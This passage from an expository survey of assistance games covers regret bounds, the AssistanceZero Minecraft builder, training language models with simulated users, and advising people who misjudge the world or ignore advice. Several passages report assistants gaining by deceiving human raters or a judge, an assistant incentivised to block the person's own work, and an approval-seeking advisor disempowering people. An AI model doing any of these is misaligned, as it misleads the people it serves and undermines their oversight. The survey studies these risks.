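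Rounding lowers the score for porridge. With every weight at one half, the score is 0.8. If the planner draws the two responses independently, the four possible policies score 1, 0.6, 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.775.

The loss can be larger when many human actions would do equally well. Suppose there are k such actions, each worth 1 point if the assistant gives the right response and nothing otherwise. If the plan puts a weight of 1/k on each right response, its score is 1, but independent draws produce at least one right response with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows, and has the same formula as the guarantee for greedy menus of promises. Si Salem and colleagues prove that a suitable rounding never does worse than 1 − 1/e for a large class of submodular functions that includes V_θ.

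A guarantee of 63% of the optimum is weak in easy games. In the breakfast game, 63% of the optimum is 1.64 points, but an assistant that picked one of its four policies at random would earn 2.1 points on average with a person who responded as well as possible.

### Why no efficient algorithm can guarantee more

This weak guarantee is also the strongest that an efficient algorithm can provide in every game. Suppose an assistant can bring one of many toolboxes, each good for certain jobs, and the person can only ring one of k bells, which does none of the work itself. A policy for the assistant assigns a toolbox to each bell, so the best policy uses the k toolboxes that together suit the most jobs.

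This is the maximum coverage problem, which Feige calls max k-cover in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*. Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover all the elements from those in which any k sets cover at most slightly more than 63% of them.

An efficient learner that guaranteed, say, 70% could tell these kinds of collection apart. Someone could run it on randomly drawn jobs until its average regret was small, then check what fraction of the jobs each of its policies covered. If any policy covered clearly more than 63%, the collection must be of the first kind.

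The random draws might cause the learner to miss a good collection, but never to mistake a bad one for a good one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore state that the result holds unless RP = NP, where RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with only this kind of one-sided error. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. The theorem is about the worst case, so an algorithm may still do much better on games that arise in practice.

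### Following a plan that changes

The planner chooses actions for both the human and the assistant, but a real human and assistant choose separately. The human can simulate the planner because the planner's only input is the past preferences, which the human has seen. In each round, the human follows the planner's current human policy. The assistant can't run the same simulation, so it has to learn the matching responses from its rewards.

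Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the regret of the two learners is at most the sum of three terms:

planner's regret + assistant's tracking regret over S switches + δT.

S is a limit on how often the planner changes policies, and δ is the probability that it exceeds the limit. Setting δ to 1/T makes the last term equal to 1. Tracking regret compares a learner with the best sequence of policies with a given number of changes, instead of with a fixed policy.

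The proof adds and subtracts what the planner's pair would have earned. The gap between the benchmark and the planner's pair is the planner's regret. The remaining gap exists only because the assistant is not yet giving the planner's responses. Those responses stay the same between switches, so the assistant has a fixed target to learn, and its tracking regret limits how much it can lose while learning.

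The human's plan must therefore be stable, and the assistant must adapt quickly. If the meaning of a mug changed every morning, no assistant could learn it. Rounding with fresh random draws could change the policy even when the fractional plan stayed the same, so the planner draws its random numbers once and reuses them in every round. It also uses an optimisation method that usually leaves the fractional plan unchanged, so the plan changes only about √T times, up to logarithmic factors.

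The assistant's algorithm runs a separate learner for each human action, one for mugs and one for bowls, and each learner must track changes well. The algorithm doesn't need the possible preferences or the reward function as input.

Over T rounds, tracking S changes loses about √(TS) points. When S is √T, the loss is about T^(3/4), the rate in the main theorem. For 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000 points, or a tenth of a point per round, ignoring constant factors.

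### A code agreed in advance

The rate improves to about √T if the human and assistant share a code before they start. Whenever the planner switches, the human announces the change with a prearranged random string of actions, then uses further actions to communicate the assistant's new policy. With 1,000 breakfasts, the announcement would take 20 mornings, during which the person would choose mugs and bowls in a set order regardless of what they wanted to eat. Communicating the new policy would take two more mornings. The string is long enough that the chance of it ever appearing by accident is at most one in 1,000.

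Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the √T rate as optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound uses regret with α = 1 in a game where the assistant guesses the outcome of a slightly biased coin. When α is 63%, random guessing already beats the benchmark in that game, so the proof doesn't establish that the discounted regret must grow this fast.

In practice, the constants matter more. If each side has five actions and the unspecified constant in the main theorem is set to 1, the regret bound exceeds the most the benchmark could earn until roughly round two trillion. With the shared code, it does so until about round 260 million. Actual performance could be far better than these upper bounds suggest, but the paper reports no experiments that test this.

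### Preferences that respond to what happened

The theorems hold only for an oblivious sequence of preferences, meaning one fixed before the first round. The preferences can vary with mood or season, or change unexpectedly, but they cannot depend on earlier rounds, as they would if a person wanted muesli today because they had porridge yesterday. A sequence that allows such dependence is called adaptive.

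The guarantee fails against an adaptive adversary. Suppose a person may want any one of three items but can send only two signals, and the person and assistant earn a point only if the assistant brings the right item. They may act at random, but the adversary knows their probabilities. To succeed more than half the time on an item, they need a signal that the assistant answers with that item more than half the time. Each signal can meet this condition for only one item, so they succeed at most half the time on at least one of the three, and the adversary makes the person want that one.

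The pair then earns at most half a point per round on average. In hindsight, a fixed pair of policies could have got the two more common items right and only the rarest one wrong, earning at least two thirds of a point per round on average. The regret over T rounds is therefore at least T/6, so the average regret per round stays at or above 1/6 however large T is.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues state this result for α = 1. The same argument fails against the discounted benchmark in this example, because 63% of two thirds is less than a half, but it works if there are more items. With ten items and nine signals, the loss is at least 0.63 × 0.9 − 0.5, or about 0.07 points per round.

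A planner that rarely switches actions is especially vulnerable to an adversary that reacts to its choices. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) describes an adversary that assigns a loss of one point whenever a learner repeats its last action. Against this adversary, a learner that may switch at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds has a regret of at least about 4,900.

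Ordinary regret is a questionable benchmark when preferences respond to the learner's actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that it compares the learner's actions with alternative ones, but evaluates the alternatives as if the environment had still reacted to the learner's actual choices. Different breakfasts would have led to different cravings, so it makes little sense to score them against the cravings that the actual breakfasts produced. The paper proposes policy regret, which lets the environment react to the alternative actions.

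No algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every adaptive adversary, because the first action might determine all later rewards. But if the environment remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, a learner can repeat each action for a block of rounds and wait for the effects of the last block to fade. With a fixed set of actions, this gives regret of order T^(2/3). Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, likewise find that limits on memory are necessary when opponents react to past play.

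Someone who merely tires of yesterday's breakfast has a short memory in this sense, so a guarantee may be possible for such people, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove results only for the two extremes. If the assistant's help itself changes what the person wants, there is the further problem of which preferences should count.

### What the human has to do

This model puts the burden of reasoning on the human, whereas in the hidden-goal models the human acted by habit and the assistant did the reasoning. The human has to know the reward for every combination of actions and preferences, remember every past preference, update the fractional plan and then act on the result. For example, they may have to fetch a mug when they want porridge, before the assistant has learned to respond to a mug with hot water. The calculation takes polynomial time, but a person could not do it during an everyday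 task such as making breakfast.

People can establish conventions with much cruder methods. In Cochran and Barrett's experiments, groups of six senders and six receivers played signalling games with changing, anonymous partners, usually for 60 rounds. Seven of eight groups came close to a perfect convention when the game had two states, two signals and two acts, as did five of eight when there were six signals for the two states. The players mostly seemed to keep choices that worked and, somewhat reluctantly, to change those that failed.

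This is encouraging for assistants, but the games were small, and players had trouble in the games where this rule works badly. People also don't reliably drive their regret to zero. In the simulated advertising auctions of *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), bidders' regret fell with experience but was still around 15% near the end. The theorem for assistance games doesn't cover the case where the human uses a cruder rule than the planner.

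One remedy would be for the person to tell the assistant after each round what they had wanted. Both could then run the same planner with the same random numbers, which would eliminate the loss from coordination. The person would only have to look up the action for that day's preference in a table. But they would have to report their preference honestly and precisely every time. Even the original scheme requires the assistant to see a numerical reward after each round, which a person doesn't provide by simply accepting the outcome.

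### Rounds that leave nothing behind

The assistant learns by trying responses, some of which will be wrong. It loses at most one point for a mistake, and the next round starts afresh. For the helper in the corridor, however, opening the wrong gate permanently locks the other. If a mistake could spoil all later rounds, a learner might never recover from its first experiment, even if its regret was supposed to grow slowly.

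Separate rounds also limit each task to one action and one response. The person can't correct the assistant halfway through, and the assistant can't start with work useful under any preference while it waits for more evidence. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether their methods extend to long interactions under a single preference, such as building a house together, where each block stays in place and limits what the two can build next.

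## An assistance game played in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues train an assistant for this kind of long interaction. A person in Minecraft builds a house from a blueprint that only they can see, and the assistant builds alongside them. There are far too many possible houses for the assistant to keep a probability for each one, as the doorman and the kitchen helper could for their short lists of goals.

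### The building task

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each either empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. At each step, both players can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. A player has over 20,000 possible actions, counting every location and kind of block, but most are invalid at any given moment. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

The goal is a complete arrangement of blocks, drawn from houses that people built freely in an earlier study. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals above 10⁴⁰⁰, compared with fewer than 20 in previous work. They trained the assistant on some of the houses and tested it on others. The assistant sees the blocks, both players' positions and everything the person does, but the two can't talk.

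The distance to the goal is the smallest number of placements and removals that would finish the house. Both players gain a point when an action reduces the distance by one and lose a point when an action increases it by one. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that an empty cell needs stone and a 20% chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone there is worth an expected 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 points. If the chance of needing stone were 40%, placing it would be worth −0.2 points, so the assistant should do something else. The assistant can dig out the foundation with little knowledge of the house, but it needs much more to add the final decorations.

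The entropy bound for hidden-goal problems is not useful in this game. With 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely houses, it would allow about 1,300 refused offers, but a simulated person building alone completed 90% of a house in about 245 actions. The bound's assumptions also fail, because someone has to remove a wrong block. The assistant has a chance of helping only because the houses people build share regularities that it can learn from examples.

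### Why trial and error failed

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the behaviour of a simulated human, which turned the assistant's problem into a POMDP. They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular model-free method. A model-free learner plays many games and becomes more likely to take actions that preceded high rewards, without learning to predict what the human will do.

An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house it could see. When the house was hidden, the first version of the assistant built none of it. The reward was too noisy to learn from, because it also depended on the human's actions and because a reasonable guess about a block sometimes lost a point. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it mainly learned to leave blocks alone.

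The researchers then tried 21 combinations of adjustments. The best assistant built 7.2% of the house, and the worst did net damage equal to 14.4% of it. One of the more useful adjustments was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, but this changes the game by giving the assistant a reason to stop the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

### Planning with predictions

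The successful algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero simulates sequences of moves and uses a neural network to decide which are worth exploring. It needs to know what each move leads to and how the result scores. In the building game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the score depends on a house the assistant can't see. So the network has four outputs, of which the last two are new:

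- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- how much reward to expect from here on
- how likely each kind of block is in each cell of the finished house
- how likely the human is to take each possible action next

The third output replaces a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses with ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells. This is enough to score any action, because the points for a block depend only on its own cell. The probabilities can't show how cells are related, for example that the walls are either all oak or all stone, but the network revises the probabilities for every cell when the human places the first piece of oak. Other goals can't be scored one part at a time like this, such as writing a computer program, where a single wrong line can stop the whole program from working.

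Before each action, the assistant runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats the following steps:

1. Starting from the history h so far, pick the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average result of a in earlier simulations, π is the network's first output, N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried a, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c sets how much to explore.
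2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new state and its expected reward, averaging over the predicted house.
4. Continue until the search reaches a history it hasn't visited before. Let the network estimate the reward from there, and use the result to update the averages for the actions that led to it.

The assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. Unlike Fern and colleagues' expected-Q rule, the search doesn't assume that no uncertainty will remain after one move, because the network updates its estimate of the house after every simulated human action.

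After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the human's moves and the true house, which is known in simulation. The network's predictions of the house tended to drift towards the most recent examples, so training also penalises moving too far from earlier predictions.

Paired with the same simulated human that PPO had failed to help, the new assistant built 27% of the house. It did just as well with the search switched off after training, so the search was useful mainly for training. In a separate test, a version without memory built nothing useful.

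### Building a simulated person

The assistant's performance is limited by the quality of its model of the human, so Laidlaw and colleagues built and compared eight such models. They recorded 18 episodes of five people building houses. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player acted as the assistant.

Two of the models learned to earn reward without using these recordings. One of them, trained with PPO, was roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated the recorded people, using the solo episodes, the assisted ones or both. The last three used piKL, a tree search that starts from an imitation model's predictions and looks for actions that earn reward and that a person might take.

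The table compares four of the models with real people building alone. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on people's recorded actions, which is lower when a model assigns those actions a higher probability.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
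| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-seeking models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation models predicted each action well, but their small errors accumulated and they built more slowly than people. Only the piKL models came close to people's building speed while also predicting their actions fairly well. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight, the reward-seeking models produced the worst assistants and the piKL models the best.

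This is a reason for caution about the many models of assistance that assume a Boltzmann-rational human. Imitation models with memory also predicted people better than those given only the current state, although the human in the formal model has no memory.

### Results with simulated people

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model trained on all the recordings and compared their assistant with two others. One worked like autocomplete. It learned to predict the human's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes and acted only when confident. The other was the first assistant, trained further to imitate the expert helper in the recordings, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on answers written by people. The table also gives the earlier results for PPO.

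| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Imitates expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

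With the piKL human, the new assistant saved 66 actions, or 27%, while the other two saved four or five. But the imitating assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to learn from. Testing 540 combinations of settings for it could not make up for so little data, so its poor result is weak evidence about imitation in general.

The researchers also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method they hope to replace. RLHF relies on people comparing single responses, and the researchers saw no sensible way to judge whether an assistant should have stepped left or up.

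### Sixteen real builders

In the study with real people, 16 participants each built one house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it once alone, once with the new assistant, once with the imitating assistant and once with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice. Nobody told them which helper they had, and none of the helpers had seen the house before.

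Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than when building alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 out of 5, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert (90% confidence intervals). Because the study had so few participants, it is better evidence that the assistant helps than of how much it helps.

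Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case shown on the project page for *AssistanceZero*, the assistant had built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest. Breaking a block is evidence about the house, and the network had learned, without a programmed rule, that if one part of a wall is too high, the rest probably is too. In other cases, the assistant dug out a foundation after the person had marked the outline, and finished a roof while the person worked elsewhere.

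### A best response to one model of people

Since the human's policy is fixed in training, the algorithm looks for the assistant's best response to it, not the best pair of policies. The piKL human even plans as if the other player will do nothing, so it is closer to Fern and colleagues' oblivious human than to the cook who waits to signal that they want a sandwich. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people and assistants can develop a shared way of signalling.

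The Minecraft experiment shows that an assistant can act well under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals, which many researchers had considered computationally infeasible. There is no guarantee of how close the assistant comes to the best possible one, and the human expert's higher rating suggests it could be improved. The method also needs example goals that resemble the real ones and a simulator that reveals the true goal after each game. Minecraft houses meet both conditions, but most of what people want from an assistant has no complete specification like a house's blueprint.

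### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless propose assistance games as a replacement for RLHF in training language models. The players' actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goals would come from a large set of written task descriptions. One language model would play the human, and another would use the task description to judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the code has to pass.

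The main argument for the proposed game is that it removes an incentive to deceive. An assistant trained with RLHF can gain by making bad work look good to the people who rate it. In the game, fooling the simulated human earns nothing, because the judge is given the real task. If some of the tests are hidden from the human, the assistant also has a reason to look for bugs the human would miss. But if the assistant can learn to fool the judge, it still has an incentive to deceive.

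Several groups have since applied assistance games to language models without training them this way. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* relies on prompting, and a small test suggests that the hard part is generating candidate goals. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the paper's method of ranking goals in pairs always put the right answer first if it was among the candidates. When a language model had to generate the candidates, accuracy fell to 33%.

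*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. The paper's assistant uses a language model to propose and weigh possible meanings of a request. It then simulates the user's replies and asks a question only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

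Suppose the more likely reading of a request has a probability of 0.7, the right result is worth 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the assistant gets only one attempt, acting without asking is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 0.9. But if the user can correct a wrong attempt, and the correction also subtracts 0.1, acting without asking is worth 1 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.97, so it is better than asking.

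In household planning tasks with simulated users, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. General-purpose reasoning models asked for less clarification when they were allowed to reason more.

The company Gensyn has also tried the idea with programmers. Its assistant, described in *Introducing CodeAssist*, used an existing language model to write code and a small second model, trained on which lines the user kept or deleted, to decide when to step in. The announcement included no measurements of how well this worked, and Gensyn no longer maintains the assistant, according to *CodeAssist (Paused)*.

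Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the training proposal in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained a small language model in conversations with a simulated user whose intention was visible to the judges but not to the model. They repeated the training with different simulated users, changing nothing else. One was a language model told to play a human, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

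The assistant trained with the role-player raised its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that role-player, but almost none of this gain carried over to real people. In a study of writing tasks, 283 participants preferred its replies to those of the untrained model 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

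Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to role-players being too cooperative and predictable, whereas real users withhold information and phrase things confusingly. Using a larger model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful for training but brought no significant gain for the role-player. As in Minecraft, a simulated human that behaved like a person was more useful than one that was merely capable.

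*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a variant that takes the reward from the simulated user instead of a separate judge. Assistants trained this way met more of the requirements in a benchmark of 1,024 tasks than those trained with a judge, and training took much less computation. However, taking the reward from the simulated user weakens the argument about deception, because an assistant that misleads that user may again be rewarded for it.

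## Advising a human who misjudges the world

When people in the earlier models act against their own interests, they usually do so by accident, like the one in ten who steps the wrong way in the corridor. But people also make systematic mistakes because they are wrong about what their actions will lead to. Someone can know where they want to go and still avoid the quickest road because they think it is far more dangerous than it is.

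*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "helper-AI problem" for helping a human who misjudges the world. The human and the assistant share a reward function that both of them know, so the assistant doesn't have to infer a goal. The assistant also has the correct transition probabilities, while the human's may be wrong.

### Leading by commitment

The assistant commits itself to a policy at the start. The human, who knows that policy, then chooses the response that looks best by their own probabilities. Economists call this leader-follower setup a Stackelberg game. The commitment covers everything the assistant will do, unlike a probabilistic commitment, which is a promise of one result by one deadline. Dimitrakakis and colleagues treat the best response as the point a person would reach after adapting to the assistant over time, not as something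 people really calculate.

In an intervention game, the human can override the assistant's actions but incurs a penalty for doing so. Suppose the assistant drives a car on a three-lane road. A trip is worth 4 points in the slow lane, 6 in the middle lane and 8 in the fast lane, and a crash subtracts 100. The human thinks crashes are five times as likely as they are.

| Lane | True chance of a crash | True value | Chance the human expects | Value the human expects |
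|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 4 | 0% | 4 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 5.5 | 2.5% | 3.5 |
| Fast | 1% | 7 | 5% | 3 |

The human can override the assistant and choose the car's lane, but loses 0.8 points for doing so. They have to decide whether to override before they see which lane the assistant picks.

If the assistant commits to the fast lane, the human expects 3 points from staying there and 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 from moving to the slow lane, so they override the assistant and the trip is worth 3.2. It would have been worth 4 if the assistant had shared the human's mistake and driven in the slow lane from the start.

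If the assistant commits to the middle lane, the human expects 3.5, leaves the assistant alone and gets 5.5. The assistant can do better still by choosing at random. If it takes the fast lane just under 60% of the time and the middle lane otherwise, the human still expects slightly more than 3.2, and the true value is almost 6.4.

This works only because the assistant has committed itself in advance. Once the human has decided not to override, the assistant would do better by taking the fast lane every time, and if the human expected this, they would override.

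Dimitrakakis and colleagues' algorithm makes this kind of calculation at every step, working backwards from the last. For each action the human might take, a linear program finds the assistant's best random mix of actions that makes the human prefer it, and the algorithm keeps the best of these. The result is approximately optimal. The human's choice at each step depends on everything the assistant will do later, so the best policy can depend on how the two reached their current state as well as on the state itself. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard.

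### What the mistake costs

To bound the cost of the human's error, Dimitrakakis and colleagues measure how much each agent's actions matter. The influence of agent i in state s, according to agent j's model μⱼ, is

Iᵢⱼ(s) = max ‖μⱼ(· | s, a, b) − μⱼ(· | s, a′, b)‖₁.

Here a and a′ are any two actions of agent i, b is any action of the other agent, and the double bars add up the differences in probability over all possible next states. Influence ranges from 0, when agent i's actions don't affect the next state, to 2. In the car, moving from the slow lane to the fast one raises the true chance of a crash by one percentage point and lowers the chance of avoiding one by the same amount. Counting only whether the car crashes, the assistant's actual influence is 0.02, but the human believes it is 0.10.

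An assistant that plays its part in the best joint plan, as if the human's model were correct, loses at most 2γD/(1 − γ)² relative to that plan. Here γ is the discount factor, D is the largest disagreement between the two models, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, as in the paper's experiments, the bound is 760 times D. Total discounted reward cannot exceed 20, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.026.

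A second bound replaces the disagreement between the models with the difference between what the human does and what the joint plan required of them, weighted by the human's actual influence. Even absurd beliefs add nothing to this bound if the human still acts as the plan required.

The paper also bounds what the assistant can gain from knowing the human's model. Let Δ be the improvement available if the human kept responding as they do to the naive plan while the assistant switched to the best policy for that response. The assistant can secure at least

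Δ − γd₁/(1 − γ)² + (g/2) × (d₁/d₂)

by mixing some of the new policy into the old one. Here d₁ is the size of the switch weighted by the assistant's actual influence, d₂ is its size in the human's eyes, and g is the margin by which the human prefers their current response to any other. The theorem requires Δ to be positive. In the car game it is zero, because nothing the assistant does matters while the human is overriding it, so the theorem misses the gain from 3.2 to almost 6.4.

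The experiments simulated a highway and a person gathering food while maintaining a shelter. In both, an assistant that knew the human's model of the world earned considerably more reward than a naive one, and choosing at random helped slightly. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive assistant did worse than one that shared the human's errors, as in the car example.

The method requires the assistant to know exactly how the human is wrong, and the human to know the assistant's policy. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) objects that people can often see what a machine does but not its whole policy, and that it may be impossible to make them act as followers. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds the same limit with a different objective. It proves that a robot designed to preserve human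 power never does worse by committing to its policy, but concedes that the robot usually can't communicate every detail of a complicated one.

### Good plans can make bad advice

An assistant that can only give advice has less control, because the human decides whether to follow it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by about 6%.

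Recommending the best plan can backfire when people follow only part of it, as an example from *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows. A user can go left for half a point, or go right to a second junction, where right earns a point and left loses one. The best plan is to go right twice. Without advice, an inexperienced user goes left and gets half a point. If they follow only the advice to go right at the first junction, they choose at random at the second and average zero points.

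Suppose the assistant recommends going right both times and the user accepts each suggestion with probability p. The average result is (1 − p)/2 + p². If p is 0.3, this is 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 the user would get alone. The first suggestion leads them to a place where they need the second, which they will probably ignore. The advice helps only if p is above 0.5.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if people follow advice less than 100% of the time, however close to 100% that rate is, recommending the optimal plan can be arbitrarily worse than giving no advice. In one five-state example with a discount factor of 0.5, recommending the optimal plan does harm unless people follow it more than 95% of the time.

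The assistant can account for refusals when it chooses its advice. If it knows how often the person ignores it and what they do instead, it can find the best advice by solving an ordinary MDP. Advice chosen this way never leaves the person worse off on average than no advice, because the assistant can always recommend what they would have done anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice stays the same if people ignore suggestions at the worst possible moments instead of at random, as long as they still follow each suggestion at least as often.

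Dieckow and Murena's assistant keeps beliefs about how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what policy the user would follow without one, and it updates these beliefs after every action. An action that matches the suggestion is evidence that the user accepted it, but weaker evidence if the user would probably have done the same thing alone.

In tests, the assistant advised simulated users crossing a grid. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it did significantly better than an assistant that recommended the optimal route, and matched one that knew the user's parameters from the start. Errors reduced performance most when an assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions.

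### Learning someone's biases from their refusals

Both of those papers assume that the assistant knows what counts as success. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) drops this assumption. The assistant starts without knowing the person's reward function (parameters ω) or biases (parameters θ). "Zero-shot" means that it has never seen this person tackle this problem, so it has to learn the reward function and biases while helping.

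In each round the assistant recommends an action a′, and the person does the following:

1. They think of an action a of their own, with Boltzmann probabilities.
2. They compare it with the recommendation and switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q(a′) − Q(a)))), where Q is the value of each action as the person sees it.
3. They act, and only their action changes the world.

Since Q includes the person's biases, they may reject excellent advice because it looks bad to them. A refusal can therefore mean either that the assistant is wrong about what the person wants or that the person has misjudged the advice.

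Suppose someone planning a day out refuses a museum on the other side of town. The assistant initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this person likes art. Art lovers refuse such a museum 10% of the time, and people who dislike art refuse it 90% of the time. An assistant that ignores biases would lower its estimate to 10%.

But if half of all people never consider anything far from their current route, the probability falls only to about 37%, because the distance alone might explain the refusal. The assistant could now suggest a small gallery nearby. If art lovers accept such a suggestion 90% of the time and others 10%, a yes would raise the probability to about 84%. It would also suggest that the person refused the museum because of its distance.

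The assistant accounts for this kind of learning when it plans. It uses a Monte Carlo tree search like the one in Minecraft, but before simulating each future, it samples a possible person, with their own wishes and biases, from its current beliefs. This lets it find suggestions that are worth making partly because different people would react to them differently. In the day-trip experiment, the search ran 750,000 simulations.

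That experiment had simulated people choose from 100 places to visit within 12 hours. About half had an anchoring bias and would not add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. From 18 interactions onwards, people who received advice had significantly better plans than those whose assistants learned their preferences and then took over. Assistants that assumed everyone was biased, or that nobody was, did worse than the one that inferred whether each person was biased.

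In the second experiment, people managed stocks of three products for 50 rounds and consistently overestimated or underestimated demand.

| Who made the decisions | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 123.7 |
| Human with advice | 185.5 |
| Human with advice, or the assistant directly | 175.0 |
| Human for ten rounds, then the assistant | 165.6 |
| Assistant, returning control when unsure | 163.1 |
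| Assistant that knew the true rewards | 187.6 |

An assistant that gave advice achieved nearly as much as one that knew the true rewards. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to people rejecting bad suggestions, whereas nobody stops an automated assistant that has guessed wrong. They note that this protection fails if a bias leads someone to accept bad advice.

The simulated people also followed the same model of behaviour that the assistant used to understand them, and the paper doesn't test what happens if that model is wrong. This is a serious gap, given the experience with role-playing users in language-model training.

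### Reminding people instead of instructing them

Some mistakes come from forgetting. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user who acts sensibly on a belief distorted by their memory. The user has to look at an object in one room of a maze and then walk to the matching exit. At every step, they lose each memory of the object with a fixed probability.

The forgetting rate affects how users behave in the maze. With perfect memory, they look once and go straight to the exit. At a forgetting rate of 40%, they stay to look several times, and at 70% they set off, forget and go back to check. Users who forget at once guess without looking. An observer who knows the maze can estimate the forgetting rate from this behaviour. In simulations, the average error in this estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps.

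The assistant can stay silent, remind the user of what they saw, or tell them where to go. It incurs a small penalty for a reminder and a larger one for directions. After training, it rarely interrupted users who forgot at most 30% of the time. It gave moderately forgetful users more help, including reminders just before they had to turn. It told users who forgot almost everything where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

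A reminder corrects the user's false belief, while an instruction tells the user what to do without correcting it. In the model, users believe every reminder but follow instructions only when they are unsure what to do. No real users took part, so nobody knows whether people would respond this way.

### When advice changes how much people follow it

In these models, the human's willingness to listen doesn't depend on the advice they have already had. But a driver whose car beeps every time they enter their own garage may stop noticing the beeps. In *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025), the human becomes less likely to follow the next piece of advice after getting advice they didn't need, and more likely to after advice that prevents a mistake. The assistant earns a point whenever the human makes the right decision.

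The assistant's best policy is to stay silent in familiar situations so that users will listen in unfamiliar ones. In simulations at the default settings, users were right 86.6% of the time under this policy, 83.6% with constant advice and 65.1% with none. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) also lets the assistant stay silent unless the stakes are high, although the users it models don't tire of advice.

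Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an assistant that wants approval instead. The paper responds to an old proposal in AI safety, which is to make a powerful system safe by letting it only answer questions. Its central quantity is the compliance rate ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If the present state is x and the assistant sends message m, the next state comes from the mixture

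(1 − ε) × T₀(· | x) + ε × D(· | x, m),

where T₀ describes what happens when the person acts as they would have anyway and D what happens when they do as the message directs. At ε = 0 the advice has no effect. At ε = 1 the assistant is in effect acting directly, with the person as its hands.

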